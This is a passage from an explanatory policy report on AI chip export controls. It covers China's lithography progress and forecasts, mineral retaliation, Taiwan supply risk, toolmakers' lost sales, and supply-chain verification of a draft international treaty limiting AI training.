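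Huawei is trying to make up for its weaker chips by linking many of them into single systems called "supernodes". It has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Linking chips can compensate for their slowness if the connections are fast enough, but it uses more chips and therefore more of the scarce memory.

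The last column of this table is a rough judgement of how long a complete ban would hurt China, assuming it can't get much through smuggling.

| Stage | China's substitute in late 2026 | What the leaders have | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Prototype that has made no chips | Commercial machines, with 1,000-watt sources on the way | About 10 years or more |
| Immersion machines | About five, still in testing | About 130 a year, growing 30% in 2027 | 2–5 years at 28 nm, longer at 7 nm |
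| Etching and deposition | Over 40% of Chinese purchases | Better tools for advanced nodes | Little at older nodes, a few years at advanced ones |
| Advanced logic | 7 nm-class chips in limited volume | 2 nm chips | None at 7 nm, about 10 years at 3 nm |
| HBM | Limited production of HBM3E | HBM4 in volume | 2–4 years |

### Forecasts and their record

ChinaTechNews presented the July news as an embarrassment for forecasters. A month earlier, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines would arrive in the mid-2030s.

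The original, AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, forecasts when Chinese machines that can make 7 nm chips will enter large-scale commercial use, which is a much harder milestone to reach than a first delivery. It estimates the date in two ways.

One method uses the industry's history. The world took 30 years to get from the first experimental DUV machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Another starting point is 2011, when SMEE first sold a more basic DUV machine. It took 27 years to get from ASML's equivalent machine to 7 nm production, and adding 27 years to 2011 gives 2038.

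The other method compares individual machines. It treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equivalent to ASML's technology in 2007. ASML had a machine capable of 7 nm eight years later, and TSMC was using such machines commercially after 11 years, which gives a range of 2033–2036 for China. Similar methods give a range of 2037–2044 for using EUV machines to produce 5 nm chips on a large scale.

Five machines in testing don't refute the forecast, which already accounted for the prototype and a plan to start mass production in 2027. China would match the NXT:1950i in 2027 on the forecast's timeline. If Aishengna's first machines are already that good, China is a year ahead of that timeline, and the second range moves to 2032–2035.

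However, the method could overestimate how long China will take. It relies on the history of one company, ASML, which had no reason to build a 7 nm machine before its customers were ready to make 7 nm chips. Part of ASML's 11 years therefore reflects the pace of the market. The AI Futures Project itself lists other reasons China might be faster, including knowledge of what worked for ASML, state money and stolen secrets. It also thinks AI could speed up the software and simulation work, though physical experiments would still take time.

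Its main reason to expect delay is that Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines, so their makers have had little chance to learn from production. Some evidence now suggests that this is changing. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports that SMEE told visitors to a trade fair in November 2026 that its older, dry machines had processed over 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers. The figure comes from the company through state media. If it counts each exposure of a wafer separately, one ASML immersion machine running at full speed could match it in about four years.

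Other forecasts seem to disagree by a decade, but much of the difference comes from what they count:

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Immersion machines in large-scale use at 7 nm | 2032–2038 |
| UBS, a Swiss bank (September 2026) | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028–2031 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis (March 2026) | All-Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV | 2030 |
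| Jensen Huang of Nvidia (September 2026) | Advanced lithography, undefined | 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | EUV machines in large-scale use at 5 nm | 2037–2044 |
| UBS | EUV machines | Not within 10 years |

UBS and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because China could make dozens of 28 nm machines in 2030 and still not use them for 7 nm chips at scale until 2035. Huang's forecast is too vague to test. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* replies that even the new immersion machines are unlikely to be widely used in production before 2028–2029.

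Chinese lithography targets and announcements have a poor record. A 2015 government roadmap called for domestic immersion machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. SMEE reportedly introduced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* (Tom's Hardware) finds no evidence that it went into mass production. In 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this.

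In an article written with industry executives, Chinese experts proposed a more cautious goal for 2030: stable production at 14 nm and a trial run of an entirely domestic 7 nm line. People who want more state funding have little reason to set the goal too low. A trial line in 2030 would also fit the AI Futures Project's range.

Three results by the end of 2027 would justify bringing the dates forward: production wafers from an Aishengna machine with published yield and speed, delivery of close to 20 machines, and a first wafer from the Shenzhen prototype. The production wafers would be the most informative.

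### Did the controls slow China or help its toolmakers?

Critics say the controls created the competitors they were supposed to hold back. Two analyses from the same Washington think tank reach nearly opposite conclusions.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, argues that China had the money and ambition to build its own chipmaking tools for years but lacked willing customers, because chipmakers preferred better foreign machines until they feared losing access to them. Domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market rose from 10–15% before the export controls to 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025.

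SMIC's results also suggest that some Chinese companies have benefited from US sanctions. Its quarterly revenue reached $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, when it used 93.7% of its capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says the sanctions have given SMIC a captive market for AI chips.

Gregory Allen argues the opposite in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which uses data up to 2024. The 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing foreign machines three years before the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, which began the modern series of chip controls. Research spending by China's listed toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, and slightly more slowly from about 2022. China also came to dominate solar cells and the machines that make them, without US controls as a motive.

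Allen accepts that the ZTE case made China's leaders and companies much more eager to replace foreign suppliers. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC had more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, working to remove American technology, even though it did not yet face significant controls. But he points out that wanting to replace foreign machines does not make Chinese companies able to build them, and the 2022 controls also cut off foreign parts and expert help.

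Nobody can observe how China would have developed without the controls. Subsidies, the AI boom and the controls all grew in the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the controls still let toolmakers sell far more to Chinese state-owned companies, so evidence from that period can't show what a complete ban would have done.

The market-share figures are weaker evidence than they look. Allen puts the domestic share at 9.6% in 2023. A jump to 25% a year later, while imports were booming, suggests the sources define the market differently. Stockpiling also distorts the trend. If Chinese fabs cut total spending by 10% in 2025 because they had bought so many foreign machines early, domestic toolmakers could have gone from 25% to 35% of the market by increasing sales 26%, rather than the 40% required if total spending had stayed flat.

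Comparing stages doesn't settle the dispute either. Lithography has faced some of the tightest controls and has the lowest domestic share, which seems to count against the view that controls create competitors. But lithography is also the hardest stage to copy, which could also explain the low share.

The controls probably both slowed China's advanced chipmaking, mainly by denying it EUV machines, and helped Chinese toolmakers find customers for products that were already nearly good enough. A control is therefore more likely to backfire where a local substitute is a few years away, as in etching, than where it is a decade away. A loose control may be the worst choice, because it frightens customers into switching suppliers while still letting them stockpile.

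Lifting the controls now probably wouldn't reverse China's switch to domestic technology. Allen thinks no US policy could persuade China to give up on replacing American tools. Industry observers cited in the Global Times article *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* also call the trend irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules.

### How software weakens a hardware limit

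Even if China's hardware stopped improving, its AI would improve as researchers found ways to train models with less computing. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach the same ability falls each year by a factor of anywhere from 3 to 60. The estimates may differ so much partly because "the same ability" is hard to define, since a model can match another on a benchmark but be worse at real work.

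Suppose a country has a 25th of the leader's computing power, which is close to the ratio between Huawei's and Nvidia's output in 2026. It doubles its computing power every year and can use all the latest methods. If those methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year, its effective computing power grows sixfold a year. It could then match what the leader can do today in:

ln 25 / ln 6 ≈ 1.8 years

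With 60-fold progress, the follower would take about eight months to reach the leader's current level. The leader would have advanced by then, so better algorithms don't close the gap if both use the same methods, but they let the follower build what was recently a frontier system sooner.

A fixed limit on training would eventually become useless. A model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only one in about 10 years if algorithms improved 3-fold a year, or in under three years if they improved 60-fold a year, unless another constraint, such as the memory of a single chip, prevented it. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and losing track of chips as difficult to reverse. He thinks that without the limits on research in his plan, governments could probably hold back development for only a few months.

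Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, gives followers another shortcut. The stronger model supplies worked answers that the follower would otherwise need people or a lot of computing to produce. Chip controls can't prevent this, because the follower needs access to the model, not the hardware behind it, but the company that offers the model can limit accounts and watch for bulk copying. A follower that relies on distillation depends on someone else to build the stronger model first.

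Hardware still matters after training. A country with few chips may be able to train a good model but not run it for many users. The American Enterprise Institute says that Chinese AI companies lack the computing power to serve the global public. Models that reason for longer before answering also need more computing power per answer, which makes a shortage of chips more limiting.

### Chipmaking outside ASML's line

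A different way to print chips could make ASML's machines less important. The best-known alternatives are all at an early stage:

- **xLight**, an American company, wants to make EUV light with a large particle accelerator and pipe it into ASML's machines. If it worked, it would replace ASML's light source but not the rest of the machine.
- **Substrate**, also American, is trying to build its own lithography machines that use X-rays. The AI Futures Project considers this more speculative than xLight's plan.
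- **Steady-state microbunching**, a project associated with Tsinghua University in Beijing, would use a different kind of accelerator to make EUV light. It would need a ring 100–150 metres around. The team has reportedly received funding for a test site, but James still describes the idea as an academic project.

An accelerator could supply far more light than exploding tin droplets, but China would still need mirrors and stages as good as ASML's. Substrate's approach could do more to weaken ASML's monopoly, though it would add another American supplier unless China copied it. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature, so a laboratory success in 2027 would be unlikely to affect the supply of AI chips before the 2030s.

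## Weighing the costs and dangers

Even a control that works for only a few years has drawbacks from the first day. China can retaliate, a disaster in Taiwan can cut off everyone's supply, and companies lose sales. The governments and firms that run the control also gain power they could abuse.

### China's hold on raw materials

China's strongest means of retaliation is its dominance of minerals that the chip industry uses in small amounts. In 2025 it produced 99% of the world's primary gallium and 36% of its mined antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also leads in germanium. Rare earths are 17 metals that usually occur together and are hard to separate. China does around 60% of the mining of those used in magnets but over 90% of the refining, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed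 to address supply chain risks*.

An AI processor is mostly silicon, so gallium and germanium matter more for the equipment around it. Gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips, and germanium into optical fibre and infrared lenses, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025).

| Chinese measure | Start | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
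| Licences for gallium and germanium exports | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

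Like the American foreign direct product rule, the October 2025 measure covers goods made abroad, in this case with Chinese technology. China suspended it after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, in an exchange that is the best evidence that retaliation works. In return, the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule extending the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones, according to Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls Certain Critical Minerals Related Items*. That rule would have made it much harder for a listed Chinese group to buy machines through a new subsidiary.

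The wider trade truce also expires on 10 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has already threatened countermeasures over the November rule on remote access. If the MATCH Act became law in late December, China would decide about two weeks later whether to restore its mineral controls.

The IEA estimates that full use of the October controls would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This figure is the value of the exposed production, not a forecast of losses. But the threat puts little of China's own export revenue at risk. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, values China's exports of restricted products at just over $11 billion in 2025.

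### How a cut-off would reach a fab

Yttrium is a good test case because China never suspended its April 2025 licence rule. Etching machines use plasma to remove material from wafers, but the plasma also wears away parts inside the machine. Particles from those parts can land on a wafer and ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the parts with a material containing yttrium oxide (王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*).

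When China withholds licences, the makers of coating materials run short first. One of them, Japan's Mitsui Kinzoku, said in August that it had no yttrium to spare for its customers in China. Parts makers then ration what they have. The fab would be affected last, when replacement parts arrived late. It would then have to run worn parts for longer, losing some yield, or leave machines idle.

So far the shortage has mostly not affected the fabs. China's yttrium oxide exports to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. By February, two North American coating companies had temporarily paused production, according to Reuters' *Rare earth shortages worsen in US aerospace, chips despite trade truce*. In November, the Japanese memory maker Kioxia said its production was unaffected.

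Yttrium stocks outside China are hard to estimate. In *The world is running out of yttrium*, Jacobs reported industry guesses in late 2025 of between one and 12 months of use. Japan has bought some yttrium elsewhere, but its total imports are still down about 70%, to 294 tonnes in nine months. If Japan had one to 12 months of stocks in January 2026 and its factories used yttrium at the old rate, the stocks would last between six weeks and 17 months at this level of imports, running out by June 2027. In October, the Financial Times reported that Japan had only months left, but the government denied that the country would run out.

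New supply will probably come too late to prevent a gap. The Australian company Lynas plans to start producing yttrium in Malaysia in 2028 (Kern, 2026, *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*). Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a refinery in Japan (吳, 2026, *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方*).

Chipmakers can outbid most other users of a scarce material, so fabs would probably be among the last to stop. Yttrium oxide costs about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China. Japan normally imports roughly 1,300 tonnes a year, which would cost $1.5 billion at the European price and $12 million at the Chinese one. A government planning a chip control could therefore have bought a year's stock cheaply beforehand, though it is hard to guess which material China will restrict.

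The Japanese case shows what China can do, but China tightened those curbs after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan, not in response to chip controls. It says it wants to prevent Japan's "remilitarization". The curbs are also narrow. TG&VN's *Xuất khẩu đất hiếm của Trung Quốc sang Nhật Bản giảm 98%* (2026) reports that China's total yttrium exports fell only 26%, while those to Germany and South Korea rose. China therefore faces the same resale problem with minerals as the United States does with chips.

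### Penalties for obeying foreign law

In April 2026 China issued two decrees that make it riskier for companies to comply with foreign controls. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains that Decree 835 lets the Ministry of Justice declare a foreign measure improper and order people in China not to follow it. Foreign companies that help carry out the measure may face asset freezes, trade bans and fines, and Chinese companies harmed by another party's compliance can sue. Decree 834 covers foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese ones, and restricts some collection of supply-chain information in China.

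If the MATCH Act passes and ASML stops servicing a fab in Shanghai, China could declare the American law improper, and the fab could sue ASML in a Chinese court. If ASML instead kept servicing the fab without a licence, it could lose access to American parts. Decree 834 might also make it harder for data centres to check who owns their Chinese customers, as BIS now requires.

On 30 November, American agencies warned companies about these and four other decrees. One of them, Decree 842, lets the state license a protected foreign chip design without its owner's consent in a national emergency. The threat to the best AI chips is limited, because a layout made for TSMC's process would be of little use to SMIC.

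China's commerce ministry rejected the warning, and China has made only modest use of its countermeasures so far. China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026) lists two uses of Decree 835, both against European Union investigations of Chinese companies. In May, China used older rules to block compliance with American sanctions on five companies. Jones Day found at the time that China's countersanctions had mainly targeted American defence firms. China would have a much stronger reason to retaliate against a ban on servicing, which would directly hurt the country's largest chipmakers.

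### What a disaster in Taiwan would stop

The fragility of the chain doesn't come from export controls, but controls that rely on TSMC give governments a reason to preserve it.

| Event | What would stop | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Strong earthquake | Fabs near the epicentre, with some wafers lost | Days to weeks |
| Blockade | Fuel and chemical imports, chip exports, then the fabs | The blockade plus the time to restart |
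| War | Possibly the fabs themselves | Three years or more |

Taiwan's fabs cope well with earthquakes. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, the island's strongest in 25 years, TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours. The company estimated the loss at about NT$3 billion ($90 million).

A blockade would be far worse because Taiwan imports over 95% of its energy. In war games that CSIS published in 2025, the island's natural gas ran out after about ten days and its coal after about seven weeks. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would cut world output by about 5% in its first year and a war by about 10%, or $10 trillion.

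Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. Three years now looks optimistic, since TSMC took more than four years to start volume production in Arizona, even with its own staff and suppliers.

If a war halted production at TSMC, AI chips already in data centres would keep working. But chips ship about eight weeks after TSMC packages them, so new supply would almost stop within about two months. If world AI computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, a year without new chips would leave it at 40% of the expected level. Huawei, whose chips come from SMIC, would be one of the few large producers left unless the war or sanctions stopped SMIC too.

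#### Does dependence on Taiwan deter war?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" in 2001 for the idea that China won't attack Taiwan because it needs Taiwan's chips, and that other countries will defend Taiwan because they need them too. Seizing the fabs would also gain China little. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invaded fab would be inoperable because it depends on constant contact with foreign suppliers.

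The opposing argument is that the fabs make Taiwan a more attractive target, because China could cripple the American AI industry just by shutting them down. Export controls strengthen this argument. They have cut China off from TSMC's best AI chips, so China has less to lose from a war, while American dependence on the fabs has grown. McKinney and Harris proposed in 2021 that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own fabs if China invaded. That threat would not deter an attacker who only wanted to deny the chips to the United States.

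Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so chips are unlikely to be a main motive for war. They matter more for how much each side would suffer in one. Export controls have probably made chips a weaker deterrent by reducing what China would lose. New fabs in Arizona would reduce the harm to the United States, but many Taiwanese worry that they would also give Washington less reason to intervene.

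### Lost sales and research

Chip companies argue that controls hurt the countries that impose them, because sales to China pay for research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warned that lost market share could "well undermine the competitiveness" of American firms. It also described Chinese measures against those firms. In 2023 China barred operators of key infrastructure from buying Micron's products, and Intel dropped its $5.4 billion purchase of the chipmaker Tower after failing to get Chinese approval.

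Lam Research in October 2022 and Applied Materials in November each forecast that the new controls would cost them up to about $2.5 billion in sales over the following year. The annual reports of the three big American toolmakers show what happened to revenue and research between their 2022 and 2025 financial years:

| | Revenue, 2022 | Revenue, 2025 | Research, 2022 | Research, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
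| Applied Materials | $25.8 billion | $28.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Lam Research | $17.2 billion | $18.4 billion | $1.6 billion | $2.1 billion |
| KLA | $9.2 billion | $12.2 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.4 billion |

Research spending rose by more than a fifth at all three companies, so the controls didn't cause the cuts that critics feared. But the companies might have grown faster without the controls, and Chinese buyers reduced the harm by stockpiling machines that were still legal to sell.

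A complete ban would be harder for Applied to absorb. China supplied about 30% of its revenue in 2025, or $8.5 billion. At the company's gross margin of just under 49%, losing all of that revenue would cost it about $4.1 billion in gross profit, more than its research budget. But Applied returned about $6.3 billion to shareholders that year, so it could have covered the loss without cutting research if investors had accepted smaller payouts. ASML estimates that the MATCH Act would cost it 14–15% of its revenue, a smaller share than Applied would lose under a complete ban.

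Nvidia's losses came mostly from chips it had designed for China. When the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. For its standard chips, a lost Chinese sale costs Nvidia little while memory is scarce, because another customer will buy the chip. That will change if supply catches up with demand.

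### Power over who gets compute

Controls on compute also give power to whoever runs them. Sastry and colleagues warn that such controls could threaten personal privacy, leak sensitive strategic and commercial information, and concentrate power. A cloud company's usage logs could reveal when an AI developer has begun a large training run. An official who can approve or refuse chips could favour a friendly company or punish a critic.

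They propose five safeguards:

1. Leave small-scale and non-AI computing out of the rules.
2. Develop and use methods that protect privacy.
3. Restrict compute in advance only for risks that justify doing so.
4. Review the list of controlled technology periodically.
5. Build in substantive and procedural safeguards.

The first and fourth depend on each other. The BIS threshold for remote access is equivalent to hundreds of H100s but fewer than two racks of Rubins. If BIS never revises it, a rule about large clusters will gradually extend to single racks.

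The fifth is the most important and the least specific. At a minimum, a company refused chips should get the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to someone outside the agency. Even then, the safeguards mainly restrain a government that wants to behave well. When the US government allowed H200 sales to China in return for a 25% fee, it showed how easily a security control can become a source of revenue.

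Countries without AI data centres have the least protection against losing access to compute. Oxford researchers counted only 32 countries with AI data centres in 2025. Developers everywhere else have to rent chips abroad, and a foreign cloud company can cut them off within a day, perhaps on the orders of a government they can't vote out.

*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that high capital costs and export controls together keep smaller economies from shaping AI. Its evidence comes from a two-day workshop of experts in Europe, so it shows that specialists share this concern but not what people in those economies think. The participants wanted countries to depend on one another deliberately instead of each seeking self-sufficiency, and they favoured public funding for open hardware designs.

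Compute policy could also help these countries. Sastry and colleagues list redistributing AI development between countries as one of its possible uses. But a government that receives subsidised access to compute still depends on the donor, unless the agreement guarantees a fixed amount and limits the grounds for withdrawing it.

### More fabs or tighter control

Building fabs in more countries makes the supply of chips more secure, because production can continue as long as one producer keeps working. It also makes the supply harder to control, since an effort to withhold chips can fail if a single producer refuses to join.

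Suppose three countries each have enough fabs to meet the world's demand. Each has a 5% chance of losing them in a given year and a 90% chance of adopting a proposed rule. If these chances are independent:

chance of losing all three = 0.05³ ≈ 1 in 8,000

chance that all three adopt the rule = 0.9³ ≈ 73%

With a single country, the figures are 1 in 20 and 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a defence ministry worried about Taiwan and an export-control agency could want opposite things from the same industry.

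Building fabs in countries that already cooperate eases the conflict, and most of the new advanced fabs are in the United States and Japan. But this does not help countries outside the group, and it concentrates power further. Participants in Arnez-Jordan and colleagues' study also pointed out that duplicating fabs uses more energy, water and materials.

A better compromise is to spread out the fabs and keep control over the machines. The supply of new AI chips would run out within months if TSMC's fabs stopped, but if ASML's factory stopped, existing fabs could keep producing for years, provided they could still get spare parts and repairs. Concentration is therefore much less dangerous at ASML than at TSMC, and every new leading-edge fab would still need ASML's EUV machines. The Dutch government could make each export licence conditional on the buyer reporting the AI chips it produces,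 but it would have to set that condition before delivery, when its bargaining position is strongest.

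## Using the chain to verify an international limit on AI

Reports on how many AI chips each fab makes would also be the basis for verifying a treaty that limits AI development. Export controls use the supply chain to keep chips from a rival, whereas a treaty would let both sides keep their chips and use the chain to check on each other.

The most detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley, California, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards such AI, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval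 for runs above 10^22. The ban starts at a hundredth of the 2023 US reporting threshold, low enough to cover the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet.

### The draft treaty, step by step

Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, listing its location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. The threshold is very tight for newer chips, since two Rubin GPUs exceed it.

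Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, as long as inspectors had access. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could hide chips by falsely reporting them as broken.

The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest clusters. The draft's own appendix projects that countries will register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year.

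Monitoring of new chips would begin at the fabs that make HBM and logic dies, and continue through testing, packaging and server assembly until the chips reached a declared site. Any plant that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap total output to prevent a country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

**Restricting machines.** The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Members could normally sell one another chips, but selling machines, even to another member, would require the consent of both the United States and China. The reasoning is that a chip is useful for a few years, while a country that joined, built a chip industry and then withdrew could make chips for many years. Taken literally, the rule would let China veto ASML's sale of an EUV machine to Intel, which Washington would find very hard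 to accept.

At declared sites, inspectors would use cameras and measurements of power and network traffic, and might rerun some of the declared work to check the records. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. If a member suspected a secret site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the coalition's approval.

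The weak point is the need for approval by the treaty's council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and would have to agree unanimously, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the drafters modelled the clause, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that convention's council vote to stop it. The draft would need a similar rule to give either power much assurance about the other.

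Other designs rely more on the chips themselves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines supply-chain tracing and production caps with chips that stop after a set number of operations. Such hardware isn't ready, which is why Scher and colleagues start with human inspectors.

### Why new chips are the easier part

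Inspectors would have few factories to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, most AI chips in 2025 came from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably ran in only two or three plants. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) refers to "dozens" of advanced fabs. The lower number is already out of date, since Nvidia's Rubin uses a 3 nm process and TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, and it leaves out memory and packaging plants. But even several dozen sites would be manageable, given that the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

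Most of those AI chips come from Taiwan. China doesn't recognise Taiwan as a state and would not let it sign an international agreement as one. There is a precedent for including Taiwan anyway. It isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States.

Barnett and colleagues also made a preliminary judgement of how ready each measure is. "High" means there are no technological hurdles, "medium" means significant effort is needed, and "low" means there is no working prototype.

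| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Spotting the construction of new fabs | High |
| Verifying that a fab has shut down | High |
| Tracking shipments through chipmakers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting working fabs | Medium |
| Restricting machines and materials | Medium |
| Confirming that new chips contain the required monitoring hardware | Low |

Verifying that a fab has stopped is easier than verifying what a working one makes, because satellites and electricity meters can show that a plant is idle. The same paper therefore describes a simpler treaty that would stop all production of new AI chips. The world would then lose the legitimate uses of those chips, and closing whole fabs would also stop production of the phone and PC chips that some of them make.

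Chips already sold are much harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. The paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

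They also concluded that if governments had to keep lowering the size of cluster they policed, the search for secret sites would be the first part of a treaty to fail, because a smaller hidden cluster could be in many more buildings. Inspectors could still follow each new chip from the factory and watch each declared chip, however low the limit.

Newer chips will soon provide more computing power than the old stock, but hidden older chips could still be used to break the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100s could complete a banned training run in 1.2 days.

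### Checking declared wafers against declared chips

An inspector at a fab could begin with a balance, much as an auditor compares a factory's raw materials with its sales:

missing dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield − declared good dies

Suppose a fab declares 100,000 wafers in a year for a two-die chip like Nvidia's B300. At 63 dies per wafer, the wafers hold 6.3 million dies. With a yield of 67%, about 4.2 million of them work, enough for 2.1 million chips. If the fab declares only 3.8 million working dies, it may have diverted 400,000, or its yield may have been 60%.

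The inspector's estimate of the yield therefore decides how large a theft could go unnoticed. To have a 95% chance of noticing a diversion, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, the inspector needs the missing amount to be about 3.3 times the standard error of the estimate. If the yield is uncertain by 2 percentage points:

3.3 × 100,000 × 63 × 0.02 ≈ 416,000 dies

| Standard error of the yield | Smallest diversion likely to be noticed | Chips it would make |
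|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.04 million dies | 520,000 |
| 2 points | 416,000 dies | 208,000 |
| 0.1 points | 20,800 dies | 10,400 |

Even the last row is far too coarse for verifying the draft treaty. A set of 10,400 B300s has the computing power of about 26,000 H100s and could perform 10^24 operations in 11 hours at half its rated speed. SMIC's rumoured yields run from 20% to 60%, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it had declared all of its output or only a third.

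The inspector doesn't have to estimate the yield, because fabs test the dies on a wafer before cutting it up and record which ones fail. If the treaty required the plant to keep its rejects, it would have to account for all 6.3 million dies as either good or bad, and the calculation would no longer depend on the yield. But the fab would have to show inspectors its yields, which are closely guarded commercial secrets.

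A dishonest fab could still process undeclared wafers or replace stolen dies with dummies. Memory provides a second check, because 208,000 secret chips with eight stacks of HBM each would need 1.7 million undeclared stacks. A cheat would have to deceive inspectors at the memory maker as well, or use slower memory.

### What carries over from uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare making chips and training models with mining and enriching uranium. In each case a hard-to-make input goes through a long, expensive process, and the product has both safe and harmful uses. Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on accounting. They record who has the material, where it goes and how it is used, and back up the records with serial numbers, remote monitoring and visits.

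The accounting methods used for uranium work well for chips, which are in one respect easier to account for. Uranium in an enrichment plant is a gas, so inspectors have to measure it, and some measurement error is unavoidable. Chips are separate objects that inspectors can count.

Detection methods from nuclear verification work poorly for AI chips, which don't give off telltale radiation. Uranium's radioactivity helps customs officers find it at a port and helps inspectors check what they have found.

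Sastry and colleagues also point out that a chip is more like a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself. A chip isn't used up, so the same one can be used to answer customers' questions today and in a banned training run tomorrow. Even with a perfect record of where every chip is, inspectors would therefore still have to monitor what the chips are used for.

An AI treaty is quicker to break if countries keep their chips. Nuclear specialists use "breakout time" for the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Under the draft treaty, 100,000 H100s in a monitored data centre could reach 10^24 operations in under three hours if their owner expelled the inspectors. Such a run wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous model, but other governments would have little time to react. Scher and colleagues estimate that breakout might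 take a decade or more if the world dismantled its chips and chip factories. They chose to keep the chips to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

The worst mismatch between AI and nuclear weapons is in what a leak would do. Someone who obtains a trained model's weights can skip training, the step that needed thousands of chips, whereas having a nuclear weapon's design doesn't remove the need for uranium or plutonium.

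The nuclear record gives some grounds for optimism, since few states have the bomb and no terrorist group has used one. But the nonproliferation system took decades and several crises to build, and North Korea evaded it.

### Belfield's version, without China's consent

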